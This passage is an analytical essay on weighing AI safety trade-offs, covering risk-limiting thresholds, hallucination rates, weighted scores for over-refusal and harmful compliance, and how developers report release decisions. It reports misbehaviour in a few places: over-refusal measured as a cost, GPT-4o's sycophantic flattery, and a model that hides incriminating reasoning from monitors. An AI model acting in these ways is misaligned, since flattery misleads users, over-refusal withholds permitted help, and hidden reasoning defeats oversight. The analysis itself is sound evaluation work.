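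Average accuracy stayed within the budget every time. With a budget of 10 points, it was 6.7 points below the guardian's, at about two thirds of the cost. The method beat random choice by a modest margin, except at the loosest budget, where it did worse. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, it did worse than random choice at both the loosest and the strictest budget. Overman and Bayati published every row, including the losses, so readers can see where the method helps. Reporting only the 10-point budget would have made the method look better than it is.

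Another experiment applied the method to harm, using 3,552 pairs of replies chosen so that helpfulness and safety conflict. The budget limited how much more severe the chosen reply's safety violation could be than the safer reply's, on a scale from 0 to 3. Average excess severity stayed below the budget for all six budgets tested. With a budget of 0.30, the average was 0.245, compared with 0.676 for the primary model alone, but the share of choices matching the reply that people found more helpful fell from 51.9% to 32.5%. Even 51.9% is close to the 50% expected from choosing between two replies at random, so the experiment is better evidence that the method keeps to a limit than that it preserves helpfulness.

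The guarantee covers the average over many calibrations, but a developer normally calibrates once. With a budget of 0.40, the average excess severity was 0.379 and the standard deviation across trials was 0.064, so quite a few of the 30 trials probably exceeded the budget. For the invented filter with its limit of 0.5%, Overman and Bayati's rule would allow four false alarms among 1,000 calibration prompts instead of five, which brings the expected rate on new requests just under the limit. The chosen threshold would still have a 44% chance of exceeding that limit. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of staying under the limit can allow only one false alarm in the 1,000, and its filter will then detect fewer harmful requests.

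Limiting rare harms also takes far more data than these experiments used. With 400 calibration examples, the rule can't satisfy any budget below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%, even if none of them produces a loss. A budget of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 examples. Attackers deliberately send requests that don't resemble the calibration set, so the guarantee is much more useful for ordinary mistakes than for misuse.

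### Guessing and abstaining

An operating point can come from training rather than from a number the developer sets. When a language model is unsure of a fact, it can guess or decline to answer, and training determines how sure it has to be before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this behavior with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

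The leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The other three rates here come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
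| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | not stated | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | about 2 |

The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns. For Carbon, 11% of the 42 questions it didn't answer correctly is about 5. The 65 for Opus comes from its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

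Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of these models and Astra the highest, but Argon also gives the fewest correct answers, so hallucination rates alone don't show which model is best. Carbon answers 10 more questions correctly than Argon and about 2.5 more wrongly. Opus answers about 7 more correctly than Carbon and 13 more wrongly.

The choice again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If the harm is more than about four times the good, Argon is the best of the three with known accuracy. If it is less than about 0.6 times the good, Opus is best. Carbon is best in between, including when the two are equal, which is how the net score weights them. A doctor checking a dose might prefer Argon, while someone looking for leads to verify might prefer Opus.

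Astra and Opus also differ less in how many wrong answers they give than their hallucination rates suggest. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so Astra presumably does at least as well. If so, Astra gives at most 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, against about 17 for Opus. That is a gap of at most about 2 points, compared with 9 points in the hallucination rate, because Astra has fewer questions left to get wrong.

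Comparisons also need to use the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published a month before the Carbon results, lists a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Argon on the previous version. On version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Argon's hallucination rate is 4% and its accuracy is 48%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%, so readers can't convert old figures into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount.

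Reasoning effort seems to matter less. In a September snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Reports should still state the effort level, since one snapshot can't show that the effect is small for every model.

A lower hallucination rate can come from a more cautious model or from a better one. Caution alone can't increase the number of correct answers, because a model that abstains more often gives up some lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly, so the newer model must also have improved in some other way, for example by knowing more facts. Argon's accuracy on the old test was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, so some of Argon's low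 hallucination rate may reflect caution.

Testers could separate the two explanations by measuring a curve for each model. They could tell the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer and repeat the test with different penalties. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. Testers could then compare two models at the same number of wrong answers, and a deployer could see whether a prompt is enough to make a model that guesses too often more cautious.

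## Using combined scores

A combined score makes it easy to rank systems, but readers can easily forget what went into the ranking. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries, says that weights are essentially value judgements whichever method produces them.

Equal weights are still weights, as the OECD points out, so choosing them is also a judgement. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, combines four groups of measures with equal weights and presents this as a neutral default. But its 18 individual measures can't be divided evenly among four groups, so a measure in a small group must count for more than one in a large group.

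### Every weight is an exchange rate

The most common combined score is a weighted sum. For over-refusal and harmful compliance it looks like this, with lower scores better and *w* between 0 and 1:

*score = w × over-refusal + (1 − w) × harmful compliance*

One more percentage point of over-refusal raises the score by *w*, and one more point of harmful compliance raises it by 1 − *w*. Anyone who uses this score therefore treats a point of over-refusal as being as bad as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) points of harmful compliance, which is one point when *w* is 0.5 and four points when *w* is 0.8.

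These are the scores of the five audited models from the Pareto plot, using the OR-Bench rates that Al Hasan and Biswas published:

| Weight on over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Airavata-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 26.8 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 26.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 | 40.4 |

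Llama beats DeepSeek in the first two rows and loses in the last two. When each of two models is better on one measure, they tie at the *switching weight*:

*switching weight = gap in harmful compliance ÷ (gap in harmful compliance + gap in over-refusal)*

For Llama and DeepSeek, this weight is 29.41 ÷ (29.41 + 10.86), or about 0.73. Llama is better below it and DeepSeek above it. The ranking is easily reversed. Someone who minds over-refusal three times as much as harmful compliance would rank DeepSeek higher, and a company whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous could plausibly hold that view.

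Qwen's first place is much more robust. Qwen has the best score of the five for any weight between about 0.02 and 0.98. A reader would prefer Falcon only if they thought a point of harmful compliance was at least 54 times as bad as a point of over-refusal, and DeepSeek only if they thought a point of over-refusal was about 55 times as bad as a point of harmful compliance.

However, these weights apply to percentages of two sets of test prompts, and real traffic contains far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million requests, one percentage point of over-refusal means about 10,000 unnecessary refusals, while one point of harmful compliance means one harmful answer. Equal weights therefore imply that preventing one harmful answer is worth 10,000 unnecessary refusals. At the same rate of harmful requests, Qwen beats DeepSeek only if preventing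 a harmful answer is worth more than about 180 unnecessary refusals. The real threshold is probably lower, since OR-Bench's harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones and models should refuse fewer ordinary requests. Even so, the range of 0.02 to 0.98 is less reassuring than it seems.

### Capability gains that pay for harm

In a weighted sum, a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another, which statisticians call *compensation*. Suppose a developer averages the percentage of tasks its model solves and the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. The old model solves 60% and refuses 98%, for a score of 79. The new model solves 85% and refuses 80%, for a score of 82.5. The score rises even though harmful compliance has increased from 2% to 20%.

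Some index builders use a geometric mean instead, which multiplies the measures together and takes a root. The OECD explains that this makes it harder for a high score on one measure to offset a very low score on another. This helps less with harm rates, because a system that does serious harm in 1% of cases still scores 99% for avoiding it. If the share of harmless runs falls from 99.9% to 99%, the share of harmful runs rises tenfold, but an agent that used to solve 80% of its tasks can keep the same geometric mean by solving 80.7%.

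Giving harm a larger weight in a combined score increases the capability gain needed to offset it, but still allows the trade-off. If no capability gain should offset a particular harm, that harm needs its own limit outside the score.

A combined score also double-counts anything it measures twice. A score that averages three jailbreak tests and one over-refusal test gives jailbreaks three quarters of the weight, even if the three tests rank every model identically. The OECD suggests checking for correlated measures but warns against automatically cutting their weights, because they may still describe different problems.

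### Compromises that no weights can find

Three imaginary systems have these scores for capability and for avoiding a named harm, with higher scores better:

| System | Capability | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 90 | 10 |
| Cautious | 10 | 90 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 |

None of the three systems dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Yet no weighted sum ranks the balanced system first. It scores 45 on both measures, so its weighted sum is 45 with any weights that add up to 1. The capable system scores at least 50 when capability has half the weight or more, and the cautious one scores at least 50 when capability has half or less. A deployer who needs at least 40 on both measures can use only the balanced system, so picking the system with the highest weighted sum would always give them one they can't use.

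The balanced system lies in a dent in the front. Súkeník and Lampert note that weighted sums may miss parts of a front unless the underlying problem is convex, which roughly means that the front has no dents. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied simple linear networks that have to share limited capacity among several tasks. They proved that, in general, some points on the front can't be reached by training with any choice of weights, and these tend to be the balanced solutions. When the network is large enough to do every task as well as possible, the tasks no longer conflict and any weights work.

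Hu and colleagues propose randomisation as a remedy. Choosing between the capable and cautious systems at random would average 50 on both measures, which is better than the balanced system's 45. But every request would go to a system that scores 10 on one of the measures, and an attacker could keep asking until the capable system answered.

The weighted *Chebyshev* score, which uses only the largest weighted shortfall from a target, can find the compromise. With a target of 100 on both measures, the capable and cautious systems each have a largest shortfall of 90, while the balanced system's is 55. The balanced system ranks first for any weight on capability between about 0.38 and 0.62. Súkeník and Lampert explain that varying the weights in this score can recover the whole front. This matters most to developers that automatically search thousands of versions, because a weighted sum would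 discard the compromise before anyone saw it.

### Scores that depend on the other entrants

Measures in different units need a common scale before they can be added. A popular method gives the best system 1 and the worst 0, and places the others proportionally in between. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, does this within each competition. With this method, however, every score depends on which systems are compared.

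Suppose A and B tie, and then a much worse system, C, enters. The score is the plain average of the two rescaled measures.

| System | Tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Score before C enters | Score after C enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 30% | 75% | | 0.00 |

A now wins comfortably, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose C. C solves so few tasks that it stretches the capability scale, which shrinks B's 10-point advantage there to 0.17. A's 10-point advantage in refusing harmful requests still adds 0.67. If C had solved 75% of the tasks and refused 30% of the harmful requests, B would have won by the same margin. A developer can therefore determine whether A or B wins by choosing the weakest system in the comparison.

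According to *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), Belton and Gear first demonstrated this problem in 1983, for a decision-making method called the analytic hierarchy process.

The choice of which models to include also affects leaderboards that use other formulas. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that in rankings built from people's choices between pairs of answers, including one family of models could move another model up or down by one to four places. Some of this is noise, since removing votes at random also moves models. But for 38% of models, including or removing the model boosted another model more than random removal did in five trials.

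Scoring by *mean win rate*, the average share of rivals that a model beats on each test, has the same weakness. If A beats B on one test and B beats A on another, they tie. But if a third model is added that finishes between them on the first test and last on the second, A wins 75% of its comparisons and B only 50%.

Mean win rate does have the advantage of being harder to cheat by training on the tests than a plain average. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 tests with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tests under a plain average and 22 under mean win rate. However, the choice of rival models can still influence mean win rate.

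For a report on a few configurations, the simplest solution is to set the minimum and maximum of each scale before testing and keep them fixed. Percentages can often go into the score unchanged.

### The weights inside an F1 score

Some combined scores have no visible weights. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared PreSafe with two other kinds of safety training, SafeChain and R2D. PreSafe trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its chain of thought. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests tended to rise together, so the paper summarised both rates in an *F1 score*.

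F1 is a standard way to combine two properties of a classifier: the share of harmful requests it catches, and the share of its refusals that are correct. The second depends on how many harmless requests are in the test. An appendix to *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives a formula that makes this explicit. In the terms used here:

*F1 = 2 × harmful refused ÷ (1 + harmful refused + over-refusal × harmless prompts ÷ harmful prompts)*

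"Harmful refused" is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Chen and colleagues used 313 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 45.2% of the harmful prompts and 9.6% of the harmless ones when trained with SafeChain, 83.7% and 38.2% with R2D, and 94.6% and 11.4% with PreSafe. The first row below matches the published scores, and the other two rows apply the same refusal rates to larger sets of harmless prompts.

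| Harmless prompts in the test | SafeChain | R2D | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.3% | 68.4% | 88.9% |
| 1,300 | 48.8% | 48.9% | 78.2% |
| 5,000 | 30.3% | 21.1% | 50.2% |

R2D scores well above SafeChain in the published test, the same as it at about 1,300 harmless prompts, and well below it at 5,000. Each model behaves the same way in all three rows. PreSafe always ranks first, so the paper's main conclusion still holds, but the order of the other two depends on how many prompts Chen and colleagues happened to sample.

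*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on AI models that act as judges, raises the same objection to F1 and recommends averaging the two success rates instead. For refusals, these are the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. The average doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test, but it is just a weighted sum with *w* fixed at 0.5.

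*AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests over-refusal in models that take spoken requests, uses the harmonic mean of the same two rates. This doesn't depend on the mix either, but its exchange rate changes from one model to the next. For a small change, one more point of harmful requests refused is worth this many points of over-refusal:

*(harmless requests answered ÷ harmful requests refused)²*

For SafeChain, that is (90.4 ÷ 45.2)², or 4 points. For R2D, it is (61.8 ÷ 83.7)², or about 0.5. Such a rule may be justified, since refusing another harmful request is more valuable in a model that refuses few of them. But few readers of a harmonic mean would guess that it contains an exchange rate, or that the rate can differ sevenfold between two rows of a table.

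### Why stated weights can still help

The main argument for adding a combined score to the effects table, despite these faults, is that every decision implies weights, whether or not anyone writes them down. The filter threshold of 0.8, for example, implied an exchange rate between 16 and 300. If the developer had published a rate of 100, a critic could have argued for 50 or 500.

Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, add that people can keep only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, so an assessor facing a long table tends to focus on one or two effects. The paper also cites a 1996 review of 136 studies that compared simple formulas with expert judgement, in which only about 5% favoured the experts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because researchers in those studies could check predictions against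 outcomes, whereas no outcome can prove that a weight was right. A formula can make assessors more consistent, but it can't determine how much a harm matters.

Angelis and Phillips recommend *multi-criteria decision analysis*, which EMA tried out in the workshops described earlier. The assessors set the best and worst ends of each scale and convert every result to a score from 0 to 100. They then weight the effects, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the products.

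They choose the weights by comparing *swings*, the moves from the worst end of a scale to the best. Suppose an AI developer expects harmful compliance between 0% and 5% and over-refusal between 0% and 50%. It decides whether it would rather cut harmful compliance from 5% to 0% or over-refusal from 50% to 0%. Say it prefers the first and gives that swing 100 points and the second 40. Each percentage point of harmful compliance then counts for 100 ÷ 5 = 20 points, and each percentage point of over-refusal for 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, an exchange rate of 25 to 1.

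If someone later extends the scale for harmful compliance to 10% but keeps the weights, the exchange rate falls to 12.5 to 1. The developer would appear to care about harm as much as before, but would accept twice as much of it for the same benefit. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement such as "we give harm 70% of the weight" unless they know the ends of the scales.

### The belimumab model

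In early 2011, European assessors couldn't agree whether to approve belimumab, the first new drug for lupus in 56 years. They all thought its benefits were modest but disagreed about its safety. Five experts who knew the data spent a day with a facilitator building a model to compare a high dose (10 mg), a low dose (1 mg) and a placebo on nine effects.

The weights added up to 100. The group gave 39.1 to flares of the disease, 23.4 to life-threatening infections and 16.0 to serious harms, such as tumours, that the drug might cause but that nobody had seen in the trials. The other six effects shared the remaining 21.5. The facilitator checked these judgements against each other, for example by asking whether the swing in flares mattered a little more than twice as much as the swing in unobserved harms. The participants usually revised their first answers.

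An early version of the model also counted some patients twice, because anyone whose disease score improved by more than 6 points had also improved by at least 4. The group redefined the two measures so they didn't overlap.

These are the overall scores, with higher scores better:

| Weights | High dose | Low dose | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| As agreed | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| No weight on unobserved serious harms | 46 | 33 | 33 |

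The agreed weights narrowly favoured the low dose. EMA's software varies each weight in turn over its whole range and shows how far it must move before a different option ranks first. The bar for a weight is red if that change is less than 5 points, yellow if it is 5 to 15 and green if it is more than 15. There is no bar if the result never changes. Here, lowering the weight on unobserved harms from 16 to about 12 puts the high dose first, so the bar for that weight would be red.

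A slight increase in the weight on allergic reactions favours the placebo, but the published tables give different rates for these reactions. Angelis and Phillips list them in 1.3% of patients on the low dose, and EMA lists 0.30%. On EMA's scale of 0% to 2%, the low dose would score 35 with the first figure and 85 with the second, so an error in one of the tables may be much of the reason the placebo is competitive.

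The trials had found none of the feared serious harms, so the group tried giving them a weight of zero, and the high dose scored clearly highest. Angelis and Phillips report that this helped to settle the disagreement. They describe the high dose's lead over the low dose as 6 points, but by their figures it is 13. The agreed weights and scores reproduce the second row for both doses but give about 29 for the placebo, not 33. Neither slip changes which option scores highest, and readers can find them only because the weights are public.

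Setting the weight to zero was a questionable way to use the evidence, because a trial without tumours makes tumours look less likely but no less important. The group could have kept the weight of 16 and reconsidered the high dose's score for unobserved harms, which was 0 out of 100. Any score above about 25 would have put the high dose ahead of the low dose. The assessors could then have used evidence to discuss how much the trials had reduced their fear of the high dose.

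Angelis and Phillips say that experts are often happy to give less weight to effects with poor data. AI developers should not do this, because the most serious harms are usually the rarest and have the poorest data. They should instead record doubts about the data in the uncertainty column or as a range of scores in the model.

It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the decision. EMA's committee backed the drug three months later without having seen the model, and one of the two people who wrote the account had run the session. But using the model did clarify the disagreement. The assessors had been arguing about the drug's safety in general, and the choice of dose turned out to depend largely on one unobserved harm.

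Combining scores can also reveal a result that nobody had noticed in the separate figures. In one scoring model for overactive bladder treatments, two drugs scored below the placebo because its lack of side effects outweighed the drugs' modest benefits. AI evaluators could include a comparable option, such as a system that refuses everything, to see how many points their formula gives for doing nothing.

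Not every decision needs a model. EMA's project team thought full models were most useful for "difficult or contentious cases", where the balance is marginal or many effects conflict. Angelis and Phillips suggest that a written description may be enough when a drug has one or two benefits and only minor harms, and that an effects table is enough when the lists are somewhat longer. Most AI releases with three or four important measures probably need only a description or a table.

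### What to publish with a combined score

A combined score should appear next to every measure that went into it, so that readers can ignore the score if they disagree with the weights. The report should also give the formula, both ends of each scale, and the weights, and say who chose the weights, when and why. A developer could ask deployers or members of the public to divide 100 points among the measures. The OECD considers this method suitable for up to 10 or 12 measures. Participants need to see the scales first, or they will judge how important each measure is in general rather than how much of one they would trade for another.

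The most important weights to report are those at which the verdict changes. EmbodiedGovBench advises testing at least three sets of weights and flagging any change in the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online shop, does this for a score weighted 70% on business results, 20% on reliability and 10% on continuity. The top four models keep their places under all three sets. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard weights (0.552 to 0.538), but lower when reliability has 40% of the weight and business results 50% (0.608 to 0.619).

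The switching weight shows where the ranking changes, which three sets of weights can't do, and it takes one line of arithmetic to calculate. With continuity kept at 10%, the two models tie when business results have about 59% of the weight. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026), from a field far from AI safety, comes close to reporting a switching weight. Its preferred configuration stays first while one component has a weight of up to 0.5, but loses first place at 0.6. The adopted weight is 0.2, so readers can see that it is well below the point where the ranking changes.

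The switching weight is also more useful than a coloured bar, because it stays the same whatever weight a reader starts from, while the bar's colour can change. For Llama and DeepSeek, the switching weight is 0.73. A reader who starts from equal weights is 23 points away from a different verdict and would see green, while one who starts from 0.7 is 3 points away and would see red.

With three measures, a developer can state the switching point as an exchange rate. In the invented example of a new model, the filter had 1 point less harmful compliance than the longer system prompt, but solved 3 points fewer tasks and had 5 points more over-refusal. A note on the score might read:

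"Our score is tasks solved, minus over-refusal, minus ten times harmful compliance, all in percentage points. Our policy team chose the factor of ten before testing, after consulting 40 customers. The filter scores 18 and the longer system prompt scores 16. The system prompt would score higher than the filter with any factor below eight."

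## Reporting and judging a release decision

A combined score can rank configurations, but a developer still has to decide whether the best one is good enough to release. Two people who accept every figure in an effects table may disagree about that because one is more worried about a rare disaster. The report therefore also has to state which options the developer considered, why it chose the one it did, who made the decision and what would reverse it.

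A release decision usually involves more options than "release" and "don't release". The US government asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The company already planned to make the models generally available within weeks. A report that only compared the new models with the old ones would omit the limited preview and the government's influence on the decision.

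### Weighing benefits against risks

On one view, a developer should release a system if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Drug regulators work roughly like this, and the FDA's framework has a column for recording the resulting judgement. Some AI companies say they do something similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that under Anthropic's framework the company weighs risks and benefits when it defines its deployment standards.

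The main argument for weighing benefits against harms is that holding a system back also has downsides. If a model would help doctors catch more errors, patients go without that benefit for every month of delay. A rule based only on the harm a release could do would always favour the weaker model, and ultimately favour releasing none.

Weighing works badly when the worst harm is very unlikely and nobody knows how unlikely. Suppose a full release would bring benefits worth 100 units but might cause a disaster costing a million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 units. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000 units. A developer may have no data that could tell these two apart. Now add a limited release, with 30% of the benefits and a tenth of the risk:

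| Option | Net benefit if the chance is 1 in 100,000 | Net benefit if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 90 | −900 | 900 |
| Limited release | 29 | −70 | 70 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions like this one. As an alternative, they mention *robust decision making*, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It involves testing each option against many possible futures instead of one best guess. A simple version is to pick the option with the smallest figure in the last column, which is the limited release, even though it isn't the best option in either future. The method is largely untested on frontier AI, and somebody still has to choose the futures. If the developer left out the 1-in-1,000 case, full release would easily be the best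 option.

### Limits that no benefit can buy past

The other view is that some risks are too high whatever the benefits. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want developers and governments to set thresholds in advance for such risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define such thresholds.

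Other industries have had fixed limits on risk for decades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US rule that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer can't justify exceeding this limit by showing that its aircraft is unusually cheap or popular.

A limit set before testing is harder to dismiss afterwards. This matters because the company that weighs the benefits against the risks usually profits from the release, and because benefits tend to be much easier to count than disasters that haven't happened. Raman and colleagues also argue that for severe harms, prevention has to come first, since a safeguard added after the event is too late. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

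They also say a developer can test a system against a threshold by checking whether the best estimate, or the upper end of the confidence interval, is below it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend more testing with a larger sample. They also want a margin of safety, because tests may miss some of what a model can do. For models that anyone can download, they suggest setting the limit at perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. Because attackers can often get past safeguards or train them away, they say some limits should apply to the model without its safeguards.

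The first problem with this position is that setting any limit above zero already involves weighing risks against benefits. Somebody chose one in a billion for aircraft, rather than zero, because people want to fly. Raman and colleagues come close to conceding this for environmental harms when they say that anyone calling a risk intolerable should also consider the trade-off with benefits.

AI developers also rarely know the probability of harm, so their limits mostly concern capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such limits leave out much of what determines the risk, including who is trying to cause harm and what obstacles they face.

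Setting a separate limit for each risk doesn't limit the total risk. If a system carries ten unrelated risks, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a year, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will occur that year. A developer could meet all ten limits and still have a total risk that it would never have accepted as a single risk.

Limits do have a clear advantage over comparisons with the previous release. Many developers report *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to some baseline, and the baseline moves with every release. If a company allows each model to be 10% riskier than the last, the eighth new model could be more than twice as risky as the original, even though no single report will show a large increase. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed limit would eventually stop the increase, but comparing each model with its predecessor might not.

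### Limits first, then trade-offs

British nuclear regulation already combines these positions. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the rules, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the usual principle in safety engineering is to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which involves weighing costs and benefits.

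A release report can follow the same order, first checking every option against the limits and then comparing the benefits and harms of those that pass. The invented developer from earlier, with a new model and a new filter, tries 10,000 times to get usable help with a biological weapon from each option. It would find 20 successes intolerable, so it sets its limit at 10 to leave a margin for attacks nobody has thought of yet. The third column gives the highest count consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The last column gives the developer's combined score, which weights harmful compliance by a factor of ten.

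| Option | Successful attempts | Could be as high as | Within the limit of 10? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 2 | 6.3 | yes | −5 |
| New model, no filter | 40 | 52.1 | no | −51 |
| New model, longer system prompt | 7 | 13.1 | no | 16 |
| New model, new filter | 3 | 7.8 | yes | 18 |

The longer system prompt fails, even though its measured count is under the limit, because the developer hasn't tested it enough. With 40,000 attempts and the same success rate, the third column would fall to 9.6 per 10,000 and the prompt would pass. The version with no filter would fail with any amount of testing.

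Options that fail the limit should stay in the table. Someone who weights harmful compliance by a factor of only five would prefer the longer system prompt to the filter, by 46 to 43. They can then see that the limit rules out an option they prefer, and can argue against it. Someone who cares only about the limit can stop reading at the fourth column.

The written decision might then read:

"We considered these four options and a two-month delay. Only the previous release and the filtered model are within our limit for weapons help, and the filtered model scores higher. The head of safety recommended it and the chief executive approved it. Two of the nine reviewers wanted to retest the longer system prompt first. We will withdraw the model if new attacks push weapons help above the limit. If the longer system prompt passes a larger test and over-refusal with the filter turns out to be above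 11%, we will switch to the prompt."

The 11% comes from the score, since 77 − 11 − 50 = 16, which is the longer system prompt's score. Stating the figure in advance commits the developer to something outsiders can check.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

Adding up benefits and harms can hide that they go to different people. Suppose a release saves a million users $20 a year each, earns the developer $30 million, and helps criminals take $5,000 from each of 3,000 people who have never used it. The total is $20 million plus $30 million minus $15 million, a gain of $35 million, but the 3,000 victims get none of it.

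This doesn't show that the release is wrong, but "the benefits outweigh the harms" is an incomplete description of it. The report should have separate rows for users, the developer and everyone else. Then a reader can see, for example, that the developer could compensate every victim and keep half its earnings. Releasing with compensation is a separate option, and a better one for the victims than releasing without it. The most awkward row is the developer's revenue, which is a real benefit, but I doubt many readers would accept it as a reason for exposing strangers to fraud. Leaving it out of the total avoids the question of whether it should count.

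A system's benefits, like its harms, can reach people who never use it. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, everyone who runs that software benefits. A strict filter on security research takes away some of that protection. Ziosi and colleagues show how widely to look for affected groups by citing an engineering standard that, for self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers as well as drivers.

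Under another principle, "globally at least equivalent", a new risk is acceptable if the organisation has reduced other risks by as much. Applied to AI, this could let a developer offset an increase in fraud with a reduction in medical errors. If the patients who benefit and the fraud victims are different people, the report needs to state that.

### The GPT-4o update of 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision to release it. The model had done well on standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases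 measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The comparison was sound, since the trial compared the new version with the old one. But an effects table for the update would have had several rows for benefits and none for the harm that mattered. The only evidence about that harm was the testers' doubts, which were not quantified. The table could at least have listed those doubts beside the figures, in a row with "judgement" as its unit, like the one for belimumab's unobserved risks.

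One of the benefits was partly a result of the harm. People tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model can do better in a trial that measures what users like. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, which is a shift from weighing harms against benefits towards setting limits.

### OpenAI's Astra reports

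In its autumn 2026 reports, OpenAI is much more open about what got worse. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the overview's seven main points is that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

Two of the gains are hard to judge from the overview. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't say how many flags there were, and a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 would be solid evidence, while a fall from 20 to 10 could be chance. OpenAI also claims a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals, but the overview doesn't give the rates. That claim covers only those two measures,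 and neither model dominates the other once monitorability is included.

Published figures can also change. Fortune (2026) found that on launch day OpenAI revised Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. The revision reduced Astra's lead from 8 percentage points to 7.4, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to almost five times. Because the revision makes Astra's advantage look smaller on one comparison and larger on the other, a report should list the old values with the new. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which is the right place for them.

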